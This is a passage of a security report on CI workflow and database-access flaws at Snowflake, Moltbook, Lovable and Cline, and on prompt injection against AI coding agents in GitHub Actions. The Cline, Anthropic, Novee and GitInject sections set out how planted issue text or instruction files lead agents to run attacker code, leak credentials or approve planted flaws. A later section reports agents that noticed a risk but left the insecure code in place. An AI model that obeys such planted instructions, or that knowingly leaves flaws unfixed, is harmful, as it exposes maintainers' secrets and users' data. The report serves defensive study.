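Snowflake restored the safe handling of titles the same day and replaced the Jira token on June 24. Its audit logs matched all the unusual activity to Wiz's addresses, and Wiz says it deleted the data it had accessed. The logs are not public, as The Next Web points out, and neither are the token's permissions, so outsiders have to rely on the two companies' accounts of how far the access went. The flaw was in the repository's automation, not the connector, so customers had nothing to update.

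Wiz emphasizes the five days between the merge and an outsider's discovery of the unsafe line. But the engineer had committed that line in August 2025, and it sat on a branch for almost ten months before the merge. It was harmless there because GitHub runs issue-triggered workflows only from the default branch, so a reviewer could have caught it before it did any damage.

Five days should not be taken as typical. At Nx, a researcher posted publicly about the flaw about six hours after the merge, and the attack came on the third day. Both cases became public because somebody found the flaw quickly. This kind of comparison leaves out workflows with similar flaws that have gone unnoticed for years, and there are probably many of them.

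Snowflake was lucky in who found the flaw first, because others were already searching for workflows like this one. A warning posted to a security mailing list on March 1, 2026 (Openwall, 2026) described the hackerbot-claw campaign as an automated search of public repositories. Its targets included workflows that used outsiders' text unchecked in shell scripts and workflows that didn't check who had started them. Snowflake's workflow had both weaknesses when the company merged it three and a half months later.

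InfoQ (2026) reports that in that campaign, the attacker was using a stolen token to change Trivy's repository 19 minutes after the malicious code ran. Datadog, whose scanner for infrastructure as code was also a target, released fixes within nine hours. The attacker also put commands in a branch name in a Microsoft project and a file name in Datadog's, so a reviewer has to treat those names, like issue titles, as untrusted text.

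### The September campaign

On September 1, 2026, someone tried to exploit the same kind of flaw in 61 public repositories. Researchers at the security company Radware found at least 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments. The attacker posted 77 of the 83 within 43 minutes and the other six in the next two minutes. The Register reported Radware's findings in October, and *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarizes that report.

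Each post contained a shell command meant to collect the job's environment variables, which often include credentials, and send them to the attacker's server. The command would run only if one of the project's workflows pasted the post's text into a shell script, as Snowflake's had done with titles. The targets included Trivy again, the package manager Homebrew and GitHub's own documentation.

Maintainers had little chance of spotting the posts by eye because the attacker put the commands in HTML comments, which GitHub hides on the displayed page but passes to workflows with the rest of the text. The posts came from 74 accounts. Many had a genuine history of development work, and Radware thinks the attacker had probably taken these over, so blocking new or empty accounts would have stopped only some of the posts. Human review would have come too late, because a vulnerable workflow starts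 within about a second of the post.

Owen reports that Radware found evidence of the command running in only two cases, though there could be more. Most of the 61 targeted repositories may have had no flaw of this kind. Radware can't say whether the attacker gained write access or changed any code. It suspects that one person ran the whole campaign. Radware told all the maintainers, and most had closed the hole or dealt with the posts by the time of the report, though it couldn't confirm this for every repository.

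Snowflake's new flaw stayed open for five days before anybody reported it. In the 43-minute sweep, an attacker tried a known type of flaw on dozens of projects, probably without first checking which of them had it. How long a project has to fix such a flaw after merging it depends mostly on when the next sweep comes. Snowflake's same-day repair was about as good as a response can be, but it would have been too late if a similar sweep had reached the repository on June 19.

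Later attacks were far larger, although their method was somewhat different. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reported that attackers had used 4,837 compromised accounts to open pull requests in 61,764 repositories, about a thousand times as many as in September.

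## Moltbook and Lovable: missing database access rules in AI-built sites

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, went viral in January 2026. Its founder said AI had written all the code. The site worked, but its database had no rules about who could read or change the data, so a stranger could take over any agent's account. Because the fault was an omission, it could not be traced to a particular line, unlike the faults at Nx and Snowflake. Ten months before Moltbook went viral, two researchers had found similar faults in about a tenth of the sites they scanned from Lovable, a company whose AI builds websites from plain-language descriptions.

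### Row-level security

On a conventional website, the visitor's browser sends requests to a program on the site's server, which determines what the visitor may see and fetches only that from the database. Supabase, the database service behind Moltbook and many Lovable sites, lets a site skip that program by generating a web interface, the Data API, through which the browser can query the database directly. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* says this kind of easy setup has made Supabase especially popular for AI-built sites.

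The browser sends a key that identifies the project. Every visitor's browser receives the key, so it can't work as a password, and the database itself has to decide what each visitor may do. Supabase's *Securing your API* describes two controls. Grants decide whether a class of users, such as anonymous visitors, can reach a table at all. Row-level security decides which rows of the table they can reach. For a table of private messages, it might look like this:

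```sql
alter table messages enable row level security;

create policy "owners read their messages"
  on messages for select
  to authenticated
  using (auth.uid() = owner_id);
```

The first statement turns on row-level security, which hides every row from ordinary visitors unless a policy allows access. The policy below it lets signed-in users read the rows that carry their own ID. Changing a message would need a separate policy.

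Without the first statement, only the grants control access to a table. Until 2026, Supabase's default grants let anonymous visitors read, add, change and delete rows in every new table in the standard part of the database. If a developer or agent created a table there with a plain database command and did nothing more, anyone on the internet could read and change its data.

A site built this way works normally. The inbox page requests the signed-in user's messages and receives them, so a tester can't tell whether the database would also return other users' messages. To find the fault, someone has to send a request that the site never sends. The opposite mistake, turning on row-level security without adding policies, is much easier to spot because the pages come up empty.

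### Moltbook, January 2026

Agents on Moltbook could post, comment, vote and message each other privately. The founder wrote on X, "I didn’t write a single line of code," and said AI had turned a vision for the architecture into a site.

Wiz, the company that later found the Snowflake flaw, browsed the site as an ordinary visitor and within minutes found the Supabase key in the page's code. Exposing the key was harmless in itself, but the database had no row-level security, so anyone could use the key to read and change all of its data.

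The database held access tokens for 1.5 million agents, and anyone with an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent. The agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, roughly 88 each. The database also held 4,060 private conversations, and in some of them agents had shared working credentials for other services, including OpenAI keys. The exact number of email addresses is unclear. Wiz's headline figure is 35,000, but Wiz also describes one table with the details of over 17,000 owners and another with 29,631 additional addresses, which add up to more than 35,000.

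Outsiders could also edit any post on the site, which Wiz proved by changing one. Thousands of agents read these posts, so the missing rules exposed them to prompt injection through edited posts as well as to identity theft.

Wiz doesn't report that anyone else did either of these things, though it says the exposure raises questions about all the posts, votes and scores from that period. Others could have found the fault, since a second researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, discovered it independently. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* made it public.

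The repair took just under three hours from Wiz's report, in four rounds. Times are in UTC, from the evening of January 31.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:48 | Wiz contacts Moltbook's maintainer |
| 22:06 | Wiz reports the missing rules |
| 23:29 | First fix: tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
| 00:13 | Second fix: private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that strangers can still change posts |
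| 00:44 | Third fix: no more outside changes to posts |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, including the 29,631 addresses |
| 01:00 | Final fix: all tables |

Moltbook fixed the problem quickly, within three hours on a Saturday night. Wiz traces the whole problem to a single configuration setting, but it was more complicated than that because row-level security has to be set for each table, with separate rules for reading and writing. Everyone was supposed to be able to read posts, so a check for tables that strangers could read would not have caught that strangers could also rewrite them. Nx had a similar problem when it removed its flawed workflow from the main branch but missed the copies on other branches.

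It isn't certain that an AI left the rules out, because the founder's statement covers the code but not who created the tables or whether anyone asked for access rules. Three weeks before the exposure, Supabase (2026) reported in a review of its 2025 security work that tables created by hand in its dashboard had row-level security on by default, while tables created by outside tools could lack it. Moltbook's tables therefore probably came from a script or an AI tool, unless somebody had switched the protection off.

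By then, Supabase was also putting a warning label on every table without row-level security and emailing the project's owner about it. If those features worked as described, Moltbook's founder had at least a warning on the dashboard, though someone who builds a whole site by talking to an AI may rarely open it.

### Lovable, March 2025

Lovable is a Swedish company whose AI builds websites for customers, who need no technical training. The customer connects a Supabase database to hold accounts, payments and other data. On March 20, 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked for the rival company Replit, was looking at Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal websites. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes how the site's database returned its entire table of users, with about 500 email addresses.

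Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, then wrote a script to check 1,645 projects from Lovable's showcase. For each project, the script loaded the homepage, recorded its requests to outside services and tested whether the database would return more than the page had asked for. The database did so for 170 projects, or 10.3%, through 303 addresses. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and API keys.

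The true share may well have been higher, because the script checked only homepages without signing in, and a showcase presumably features the more polished projects. But Palmer doesn't describe a manual check of all 303 results, so some may have been data meant to be public. Another engineer confirmed the problem in an April 14 post on X, describing how they got into several sites on Lovable's recommendation page and found home addresses, personal debts and API keys in 47 minutes.

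Some of these sites had no rules, and others had rules that didn't work. When Palmer went back to Linkable in May, row-level security seemed to be active for signed-in users, but it didn't stop requests from people who hadn't signed in. Palmer could still read the data, and could add a record marked as paid without paying. According to Palmer, a Lovable employee was maintaining the site.

The public catalog of software vulnerabilities lists the problem as CVE-2025-48757, which covers Lovable up to April 15, 2025. The copy at GCVE (2025) classes it as incorrect authorization, meaning that the software checks permissions but does so incorrectly. That fits Linkable in May better than it fits the sites that had no rules. MITRE, which maintains the classification, has a separate category for missing authorization.

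### Who was supposed to add the rules

NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* is labeled "Disputed" because Lovable says each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. Palmer argues that a builder should be secure by default rather than leave the whole burden to its users, many of whom don't know what row-level security is, though Palmer's employer had an obvious interest in making that argument.

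Lovable's position did not fit well with its own promises. *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that in April 2025 the company told users a site built with its service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure." In the same thread, it recommended a human security review for sensitive data. Albergotti thinks such a company could reasonably decline responsibility for its customers' apps, but that Lovable was wrong to promise security while leaving the work to the customer.

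Supabase also says that customers are responsible for the security of their apps. Both companies' terms therefore left the job to people who were unlikely to know it existed. Alex Stamos, then chief information security officer at SentinelOne, told Albergotti that letting users connect directly to a database can be done correctly, but that the odds of doing so are "extremely low."

Lovable added a security scan in late April 2025. According to Palmer, it checked only whether a table had any row-level policy, so a policy that gave everyone access would have passed. Palmer called this a false sense of security. This account comes from a competitor, but Lovable's later changes suggest the gap was real.

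The first big upgrade came in August 2025, when Andriushchenko (2025) announced a checker for exposed secrets and misconfigurations in *Lovable is where vibe coding meets security*. In June 2026, Lovable (2026) began automatically scanning every app before publication. The scan takes 10 to 15 seconds and, according to Lovable's current documentation, flags tables without row-level rules and rules that give everyone access.

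A rule can also be wrong for a particular app, such as a rule that lets every signed-in customer read every order. Lovable has a slower scan that reads the app's code for problems with permissions and private data. According to Lovable's *Security view*, the scan takes 3 to 13 minutes in most cases, and Lovable users outside the Enterprise plan generally have to start it themselves. Users can also publish with critical findings still open, unless their workspace has turned on a setting that blocks this. The setting is on by default only for new Enterprise workspaces, although a solo builder with no security training probably needs it more.

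Other builders have had the same problem. According to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*, Bolt.new ships with row-level security off by default. (The 48-day exposure in the title was a separate flaw at Lovable.) Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reported in May that the security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible assets built with Lovable, Replit and two other services. About 5,000 of them, a little over 1%, contained sensitive corporate data. That share doesn't show an improvement since Palmer's 10%, because Red Access counted material that anyone could open, including internal tools that employees had published without access controls, while Palmer tested whether databases exposed more than the page showed.

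### One site studied closely, and one survey of many

Wiz's work on Moltbook shows how much access a stranger had at one site, including the ability to change posts, and how the repair unfolded. It can't show how common the fault was, because Wiz picked the site for its sudden fame. Palmer's scan gives a rate, but only for showcase projects in March 2025, and the test was shallow. Except for Linkable, the scan shows little about what a stranger could have changed.

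Neither case shows that AI omits these rules more often than people do, because neither included a comparison group of sites written by hand. Supabase's old default would have exposed a table just as easily if a person had forgotten to add the rules. But AI builders did let many more people build sites with user accounts without ever having heard of the rules, and those people probably couldn't have built such sites before.

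In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) examined apps in more depth than Palmer and covered more of them than Wiz. They randomly selected 200 live open-source web apps that Claude Code or Lovable had written almost entirely, and searched their code with AI auditors. Two of the researchers then checked each remaining finding by hand. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 91% of the apps had at least one. Broken access control, which includes missing permission checks, was the most common type and affected 64% of the apps.

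Deng and colleagues also worked out how each vulnerability arose. More than half (55.5%) came from a security requirement that the user hadn't stated and the agent hadn't met, such as checking permissions on the server. They note that these gaps may go unnoticed because they often don't affect anything the user can see. Another 9.3% arose when an agent protected one part of an app but not the rest. In one app, the agent added a key check for new requests but left 11 older request handlers open. This study has no human-written comparison group either, so the 91% can't be attributed to the use of AI.

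### What a reviewer would have needed to notice

If someone had reviewed Moltbook's database code before launch, they would probably have seen a command that created a table of agents, with sensible columns and no errors. To spot the problem, they would have needed to know that Supabase opened new tables to anonymous visitors by default, and to notice that the command to turn on row-level security was missing. A workflow file with no permissions line is hard to review for the same reason.

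Palmer first thought the flaw in Linkable was the public key in its pages, and only later understood that the key was harmless and that Supabase exposes it by design. A reviewer who made the same mistake at Moltbook might have focused on the key and left the database tables open.

MITRE's *CWE-862*, the entry on missing authorization, rates static scanners as having limited effectiveness, partly because some functions are supposed to be open to everyone and a scanner can't identify which ones. It rates design review as highly effective. Missing row-level security is easier to detect than most missing checks because the database records which tables have it turned on, and both Supabase and Lovable now flag the ones that don't. It is harder to check whether the rules are right, because a scanner can't do that unless someone has written down what they should allow. On Moltbook, everyone should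 have been able to read a post but only its author should have been able to change it, and a private message should have been visible only to the agents in the conversation.

A short list of who may read and who may change each table would have given the reviewer something to compare the code against. The reviewer could then have tested the site as a stranger, by requesting rows that strangers shouldn't get according to the list. Unlike an ordinary feature test, this test passes when the database doesn't return the data.

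Developers seldom think of this unprompted. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) watched 14 professional developers complete small tasks with an AI assistant. Although the developers had just spent part of an hour talking about security in interviews, none mentioned it in their first prompt, and only two caught a problem that the task hadn't pointed out. One was building a feature for updating user profiles and saw that the AI's code accepted any user ID sent with the request, so anyone could edit anyone's profile. The other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and it raised one that the developer hadn't considered. The sample was small, and the developers used an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

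Asking the agent to check its own work may help less than it seems. Deng and colleagues took 70 of the vulnerabilities in their study, restored each project to its state before the mistake, and had an agent redo the task under eight different conditions. When the mistake involved an unstated requirement, the agent repeated it in 24.2% of runs. Telling the agent to review its changes didn't change that rate, and neither did switching to a stronger model. Telling it that the code had to be ready for production cut the rate to 6.1%, and a set of security instructions cut it to 9.1%. The question in Bappy and colleagues' study may have worked because it was specifically about security rather than a general request for review.

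Across all types of vulnerability, in about a fifth of the runs that went wrong, the agent recognized the risk but left the insecure code in place, often with a warning or a comment. A reviewer who read the agent's comments could often have found the problem. Wiz wrote after Moltbook that AI tools don't yet reason about access controls on a developer's behalf, but by the time of this experiment they sometimes did, without acting on it.

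Supabase has since changed the default that made a forgotten rule dangerous. *Tables not exposed to Data and GraphQL API automatically* (2026) explains that agents now create tables too, and that many of these operations "do not have a human reviewing the diff." On May 30, 2026, Supabase began rolling out a default that keeps new tables in new projects closed to the Data API until someone explicitly grants access. It scheduled the same change to take effect for existing projects on October 30, though tables that already exist keep the access they had.

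A forgotten grant now breaks the page, so somebody will notice, but the fix can expose the table. The database's error message includes the exact command that would grant access, partly so that agents can correct themselves. In Supabase's example, the command lets anonymous visitors read the table. Row-level security is still a separate step, so an agent that runs only the suggested command could end up with a working page and a table that anyone can read. But if the agent puts the grant in the project's files, a reviewer can question it and a scanner can search for it.

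## Cline and the vendors' example workflows: agents that take requests from strangers

To exploit Snowflake's workflow, an attacker had to write an issue title that a shell would run as a command. When a workflow passes issues to an AI agent, a stranger can try writing instructions in plain English instead. Cline, which makes an open-source AI coding tool, set up such an agent in December 2025 to respond to new issues on GitHub. Eight weeks later, somebody published an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program with a token they had very probably stolen through that agent. Researchers found related weaknesses at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including in example files the companies offered to other projects.

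### What the file decides when it runs an agent

An ordinary workflow runs commands that somebody wrote in advance, so a reviewer can read them. An agent chooses its commands while it runs, based on its prompt and whatever else it reads for the task. The reviewer can't check those commands beforehand, but can check who may start the agent, which tools it has and which credentials it could reach. The workflow file sets most of this.

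The lines below are shortened from Anthropic's example workflow for labeling new issues, as reproduced in *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026) by RyotaK, a researcher at the security company GMO Flatt Security. The comment was added for this report.

```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
jobs:
  triage-issue:
    permissions:
      contents: read
      issues: write
    steps:
      - uses: anthropics/claude-code-action@v1
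        with:
          prompt: "/label-issue …"
          allowed_non_write_users: "*"   # unsafe: open to everyone
          anthropic_api_key: …
```

Anthropic's action normally starts Claude only for people who can change the repository. The asterisk removes that check, so anyone who opens an issue can start the agent. The workflow token lets the job read the code and write to issues, and the job also holds the API key through which the project is billed for Claude. A workflow can specify which tools the agent may use, such as shell commands, file editing or web access.

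Environment variables reliably prevent script injection, but no equally reliable fix exists for agents, because the model receives both its instructions and the outsider's text as language. Microsoft (2026) recommends prompting the agent to ignore commands it finds in issues, but only to block simple attacks.

Microsoft puts more weight on the "Agents Rule of Two", which says a workflow's agent may have at most two of the following: text from untrusted people, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the power to change things or send data out. An agent that labels strangers' issues has to read untrusted text and make changes, so it shouldn't be able to reach any secrets. That is hard to arrange in practice because, as RyotaK points out, the agent can't run without an API key, which is a secret.

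### How an issue could lead to a release

Cline added its workflow on December 21, 2025, to save maintainers from writing the first reply to every issue. Adnan Khan, who had also posted the public warning about Nx, gives the fullest account in *Clinejection*. He writes that anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent, and that the workflow put the issue's title directly into the prompt. The agent could run shell commands, edit files and use the web. In Khan's tests on a copy of the repository, Claude ran the planted code every time.

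Whoever wrote Cline's workflow file had tried to limit the damage. The token could read the code and write to issues but do little else, and Willison (2026) notes that the workflow had no access to the secrets for publishing releases. A restricted token would have stopped the attack at Nx, but it wasn't enough to stop the one at Cline.

An attacker could get around this through GitHub's cache, which keeps files from one run to speed up the next. Workflows on the default branch share a cache, even if their files never mention caching. Cline's nightly release workflow, which published test versions, loaded some of its software from that cache. Someone who got the agent to run their code could therefore plant files there, and the nightly workflow would later run them with access to Cline's publishing tokens.

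Cline required a maintainer's approval for production releases, and the production workflow didn't use the cache. But the tokens for publishing test releases could also publish production ones. The two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tie a token to the publisher, so one token covers both kinds of release, and on npm Cline used the same package for both. Anyone who had the tokens could publish a production release directly to npm and the marketplaces without a maintainer's approval, because that rule applied only to Cline's own release process.

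A reviewer of the new workflow could have seen the danger only by knowing how GitHub shares caches, opening the nightly workflow and looking up how the marketplaces issue tokens. The agent's shell access was much easier to question, since sorting issues hardly requires it. Khan's first recommendation was to remove the shell and editing tools.

Neither Khan nor Cline says who or what wrote the workflow. There is no public evidence that a coding agent drafted it, though that would be unsurprising, since Cline makes one.

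### The missed report and the wrong token

On December 4, 2025, seventeen days before Cline added the workflow, the security company Aikido published a warning about projects that put strangers' text into agents' prompts. The warning covered agents from several vendors, and Khan says it outlined the exact pattern in Cline's file.

Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private reporting feature and by email. Khan tried to reach Cline three more times, including by messaging its chief executive, but received only a ticket number. Khan made the flaw public on February 9, and Cline's post-mortem says the company removed the workflows within 30 minutes. Cline also began replacing its credentials.

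Cline replaced the two marketplace tokens, but on npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. It then checked npm's list of the organization's tokens, which showed none because the exposed token didn't appear in that view. Trying the old token would have been a better check. On February 10, Khan passed on an anonymous email whose sender claimed to have working Cline credentials. Cline replied the next day that it had replaced everything and that an audit had found no unauthorized releases.

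At 3:26 AM Pacific time on February 17, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change, according to *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) in GitLab's security advisory database, was an added script that installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source AI agent. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the right token. People downloaded the altered version roughly 4,000 times, according to a StepSecurity figure in Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The editor extension, which has millions of users, was not affected.

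The dates suggest that the token had already been stolen when Khan published, so the post was probably not to blame for the attack. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* traces the first malicious issue to January 27, thirteen days before the post. Khan also found unusual failures in the nightly release workflow between January 31 and February 3. This does not prove that the person who opened the issue also published the package, though Khan presumes the publisher had exploited the same flaw. Cline had almost four weeks to fix the flaw between the January 1 report and the first malicious issue.

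Cline called its response time "unacceptable" in a message to Khan and promised to handle reports faster. It removed caches from the workflows that publish releases. Briefly reports that Cline also moved npm publishing to short-lived credentials from GitHub, as Nx had done. StepSecurity noticed that the altered version lacked the provenance record that Cline's normal releases carried. The npm registry accepted it anyway, as it had accepted Nx's malicious versions in August 2025.

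### Anthropic's example and its fixes

RyotaK had reported two problems to Anthropic in January 2026, a month before the Cline release, and described them publicly in June. One was a bug in the check on who may start the agent. Anthropic's action accepted any GitHub App, an account type for automated services, without checking the app's permissions. Anyone can create such an app and use it to open an issue in a public repository. RyotaK reported this bug on January 12, and Anthropic fixed it four days later.

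The example workflow was also a problem. It turned the check off, so an attacker didn't need a bug to get past it. Anthropic's documentation called that setting a significant security risk, fit only for workflows with "extremely limited permissions," and gave issue labeling as a suitable use. RyotaK argues that even this advice was too permissive, because a token that can write to issues can also edit other people's issues. The action also posted a summary of each run on a public page by default, so an attacker could trick the agent into revealing a secret there.

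The ability to edit issues matters because many projects run a second, more powerful Claude workflow that responds only to trusted people. An attacker with a token from the first workflow could edit a trusted person's request after it had started the second workflow but before Claude read it. Claude would then treat the attacker's words as that person's. As at Nx, the danger came from combining two files that each looked reasonable alone.

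Anthropic's own repositories had workflows with these weaknesses, and one of those repositories held the action's source code. The Hacker News (2026) points out that an attacker could have reached the projects that use the action by adding malicious code there.

Anthropic turned off the public summaries by default and made the action ignore issues and comments edited after the workflow starts. It also removed credentials from the environment of programs that Claude launches and limited how Claude could call GitHub's command-line tool. RyotaK kept finding ways around the fixes, and Anthropic kept making repairs, until April. RyotaK lists the problems as fixed in version 1.0.94 of the action. Anthropic rated the problems 7.8 out of 10 for severity and paid RyotaK $4,800 in total.

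On April 29, Microsoft reported another gap. Anthropic had isolated the agent's shell commands from the project's credentials but had not done the same for its file-reading tool, so a misled agent could still read the API key. Anthropic blocked this on May 5 in version 2.1.128 of Claude Code. RyotaK, who says they have reported about 50 ways around Claude Code's permission system, still advises against opening the agent to everyone, even if it has few permissions.

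Microsoft started looking into this after seeing attempts in public repositories. In one, an issue disguised as a feature request led an agent to add malicious code to a documentation page and open a pull request. Microsoft thinks the attacker was practicing on a copy of a larger project. A maintainer would still have had to merge the change, unless the project merged such changes automatically.

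### Novee's tests of three vendors

In August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at the Black Hat security conference. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged stole secrets from the vendors' own repositories, which used the default configurations. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* adds that the vendors shipped similar defaults to their customers, who could therefore be exposed in the same way.

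SC Media reports that hidden instructions in an issue could make Claude Code run an attacker's code, and that a later flaw let data out through requests to an outside site. A flaw in Google's Gemini CLI, with the maximum severity score of 10, could expose credentials. OpenAI's vulnerable workflow used more than one agent to look for duplicate issues. An attacker could get the first agent to leave behind a file of instructions that the second then followed. Checking each agent's prompt separately might not reveal the attack, because the second agent took those instructions from the project's own workspace.

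SC Media reports that the vendors have issued fixes. But projects that pinned an action to an exact commit have to update to get its fix, and projects that copied an unsafe setting may have to remove it by hand. It is not clear from any of these accounts whether a person or an AI wrote the vendors' workflow files.

### A search through 13,392 workflows

These cases don't show how common the fault is, since researchers pick well-known targets. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) searched for it in 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories, all of which used an AI-related action.

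They built a static scanner that follows any text an outsider can write, such as an issue's title, through a workflow and checks whether it reaches an AI model's prompt. The scanner then looks for two kinds of harm. The text might mislead an agent that has tools, as at Cline, or it might mislead a model that only writes an answer, which a later script uses to choose a label or build a command, for example. The scanner drops any case in which a working check keeps outsiders from starting the model.

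It flagged 519 workflows. The team reviewed each by hand and judged 496 exploitable, a precision of 95.6%. Those 496 are about one in 27 of the workflows searched. The team did not attack the live repositories, so its judgment rests on reading the files. The harm ranges from a stranger choosing the wrong label for an issue to a stranger running commands.

In 419 of the 496 cases, the outsider's influence reached a later script through a model's answer. The scanners the team used for comparison missed all 419. CodeQL found only 76 of the 496 cases, even after the team had told it which inputs were prompts. The comparison favors the new tool because the list of confirmed cases came from its own alerts. To check what the new tool had missed, the team sampled 400 alerts that only the other scanners had raised, and 13 were real.

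An action's default checks seem to matter a great deal. Anthropic's action appeared in 5,212 of the workflows but only 13 confirmed cases. GitHub's `ai-inference` action, which has no built-in check on who starts it, appeared in 795 workflows, and nearly half of them (393) were confirmed cases. Workflow authors rarely made up for a missing check. Among the 881 workflows where outsiders' text could reach a model and do harm, 38% had an effective check built into the action, and only 6.4% had one added by the workflow's author.

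The low figure for Anthropic's action is probably somewhat too low. The scanner looks for outsiders' text in the prompt, but Anthropic's example passes only the issue's number, and the agent fetches the text itself. A scanner may therefore miss the flaw, even though the agent reads the same text. Wang and colleagues recommend passing only the number as safer, provided that the agent fetches the text through restricted commands. Yet Anthropic's own issue-sorting workflow worked this way, with a short list of allowed tools, and RyotaK still misled the agent.

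Of the 496 cases, 343 were new, and the other 153 had already been reported but not fixed. The team chose 187 of the new ones to report first. For 102 of these, the project had no private channel for security reports. When the study came out, 26 maintainers had responded and 24 cases had been accepted or fixed. One was in a repository of OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. The team also found flaws in an example workflow from Google, which has since fixed it, and in OpenAI's workflow for labeling issues in the Codex repository, which OpenAI acknowledged. The study did not examine who or what wrote the workflows.

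### Attacks and defenses in live tests

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran attacks against real workflows in temporary GitHub repositories they owned. They tried eleven scenarios, five times each, on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and at least one serious attack succeeded against every vendor's agent. They also compared their results with three benchmarks that only simulate an agent's tools, and the best of these missed ten of the fourteen attack routes that worked in the live tests.

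Attacks that put instructions in the text of a pull request or issue mostly failed. None of the four worked on any of the three Claude models, though both of those tried on GPT-4o mini did. Attacks through instruction files were far more effective. Coding agents read a file in the project, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, for the owner's standing instructions. In these workflows, the agent read the copy that came with the pull request, so an outside contributor could write the instructions for the agent reviewing their work. Both attacks of this kind succeeded against seven of the nine models and failed against the other two, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

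The team then tested defenses against nine attacks delivered through pull requests. They also ran five ordinary reviews to see how much each defense would interfere with normal work.

| Defense | Ordinary reviews that still worked (of 5) | Attacks that still worked (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Checkout leaves no credential behind | 5 | 6 |
| Fewer tools for the agent | 4 | 5 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 4 | 3 |
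| The three measures above together | 4 | 2 |
| Run the agent only for trusted authors | 4 | 0 |
| All four measures together | 3 | 0 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 | 9 |

The first defense is the `persist-credentials: false` line from the style-check workflow at the start of this report. It had no downside in these tests, and Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every project that uses the checkout action, with or without an agent. Restricting the agent to trusted authors stopped every attack, but strangers then get no automated review, which may have been the reason for setting up the agent.

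The last row is the most worrying for anyone who plans to have agents review other agents' work. Removing the agent's power to merge stops it from merging a flawed change itself, but four of the nine attacks targeted its judgment, and these still produced a review that missed a planted flaw. A maintainer who relied on that review might merge the change. Restricting the agent's tools doesn't help either, because an agent can miss a flaw without using any.

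The team ran each attack only five times, and it calculated that an attack that failed in all five runs could still have a success rate of up to 43%. The team also switched the Gemini workflow to the privileged `pull_request_target` trigger, so some of the Gemini results apply only to projects that make the same choice. The vendors may have changed their products since the team reported its findings.

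### Whether agents copy unsafe examples

RyotaK writes that many repositories inherited the fault in Anthropic's example but gives no count. Wang and colleagues may have found similar copying. Of the 26 cases that maintainers responded to, seven are in files called `summary.yml`, each in a different repository and each using GitHub's `ai-inference` action. A shared template would explain this, though they don't trace where the files came from.

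People could have done all of this copying by hand, but the worry is that agents would do it faster and with less thought. An agent that has to add an issue-sorting workflow will quite likely look for the vendor's example or remember it from training. In Anthropic's example, the comment beside the open setting described it as "Required for issue triage workflow" when outsiders create the issues, while the warning about the risk was in a separate document. The safe default also looks like a bug here, because the workflow doesn't run for most people who open issues, so an agent that edits the file until it runs would have good reason to add the asterisk.

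On the other hand, an agent can read in seconds the security page that a hurried developer may skip. None of the studies above measured how often agents reproduce an unsafe example, or whether they do so more than people. Researchers could test this fairly simply by asking several agents to add an issue-sorting workflow to a public project, with the old example available in some runs and a corrected one in others. They could count how many of the resulting files accepted requests from anyone, and how many also allowed shell commands. They could give developers the same task for comparison.

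RyotaK advises projects to search their workflows for `allowed_non_write_users`. That search would have found Cline's file, and a reviewer could then have asked why an agent that sorts issues needed a shell. The search would not have shown that the nightly release loaded files from the same cache.

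## Experiments on AI-written cloud configuration

Several experiments in 2026 tried to measure how often AI models write insecure cloud configuration, mostly in Terraform, and whether people do so less often. The incidents at Nx, Snowflake and Moltbook don't show either. Most of the larger models usually wrote valid files, but they often left out protections, and some of their repairs silenced a warning without removing the danger. However, nearly all the figures come from static scanners, whose warnings can refer to anything from a public database to a missing description.

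### A file that works but isn't secure

Chauhan (2026), in *IaC-Guard-V*, uses the lines below as an example. They tell AWS how to set up new servers.

```hcl
resource "aws_launch_configuration" "lc" {
  image_id                    = "ami-0c55…"
  instance_type               = "t2.micro"
  associate_public_ip_address = true
}
```

Terraform accepts this file, but it has no setting to encrypt the AWS servers' disks, so a scanner reports a missing protection. As with Moltbook's database rules, the fault is an omission, and the servers run just as well without encryption.

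Terraform's built-in `validate` command tests whether a file is well-formed and consistent, and its `plan` command lists what Terraform would create or change. Neither tests whether the result is secure.

### Seven models and two scanners

Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, had seven models write Terraform for 17 tasks involving storage buckets, encryption keys and private networks on AWS. They wrote three versions of the prompt for each task. The first didn't mention security, the second gave general guidelines such as encrypting data and blocking public access, and the third named specific scanner rules and the settings they require. Adding an example of a secure file to half of the prompts made almost no difference to security. Each model attempted every prompt five times, producing 510 files.

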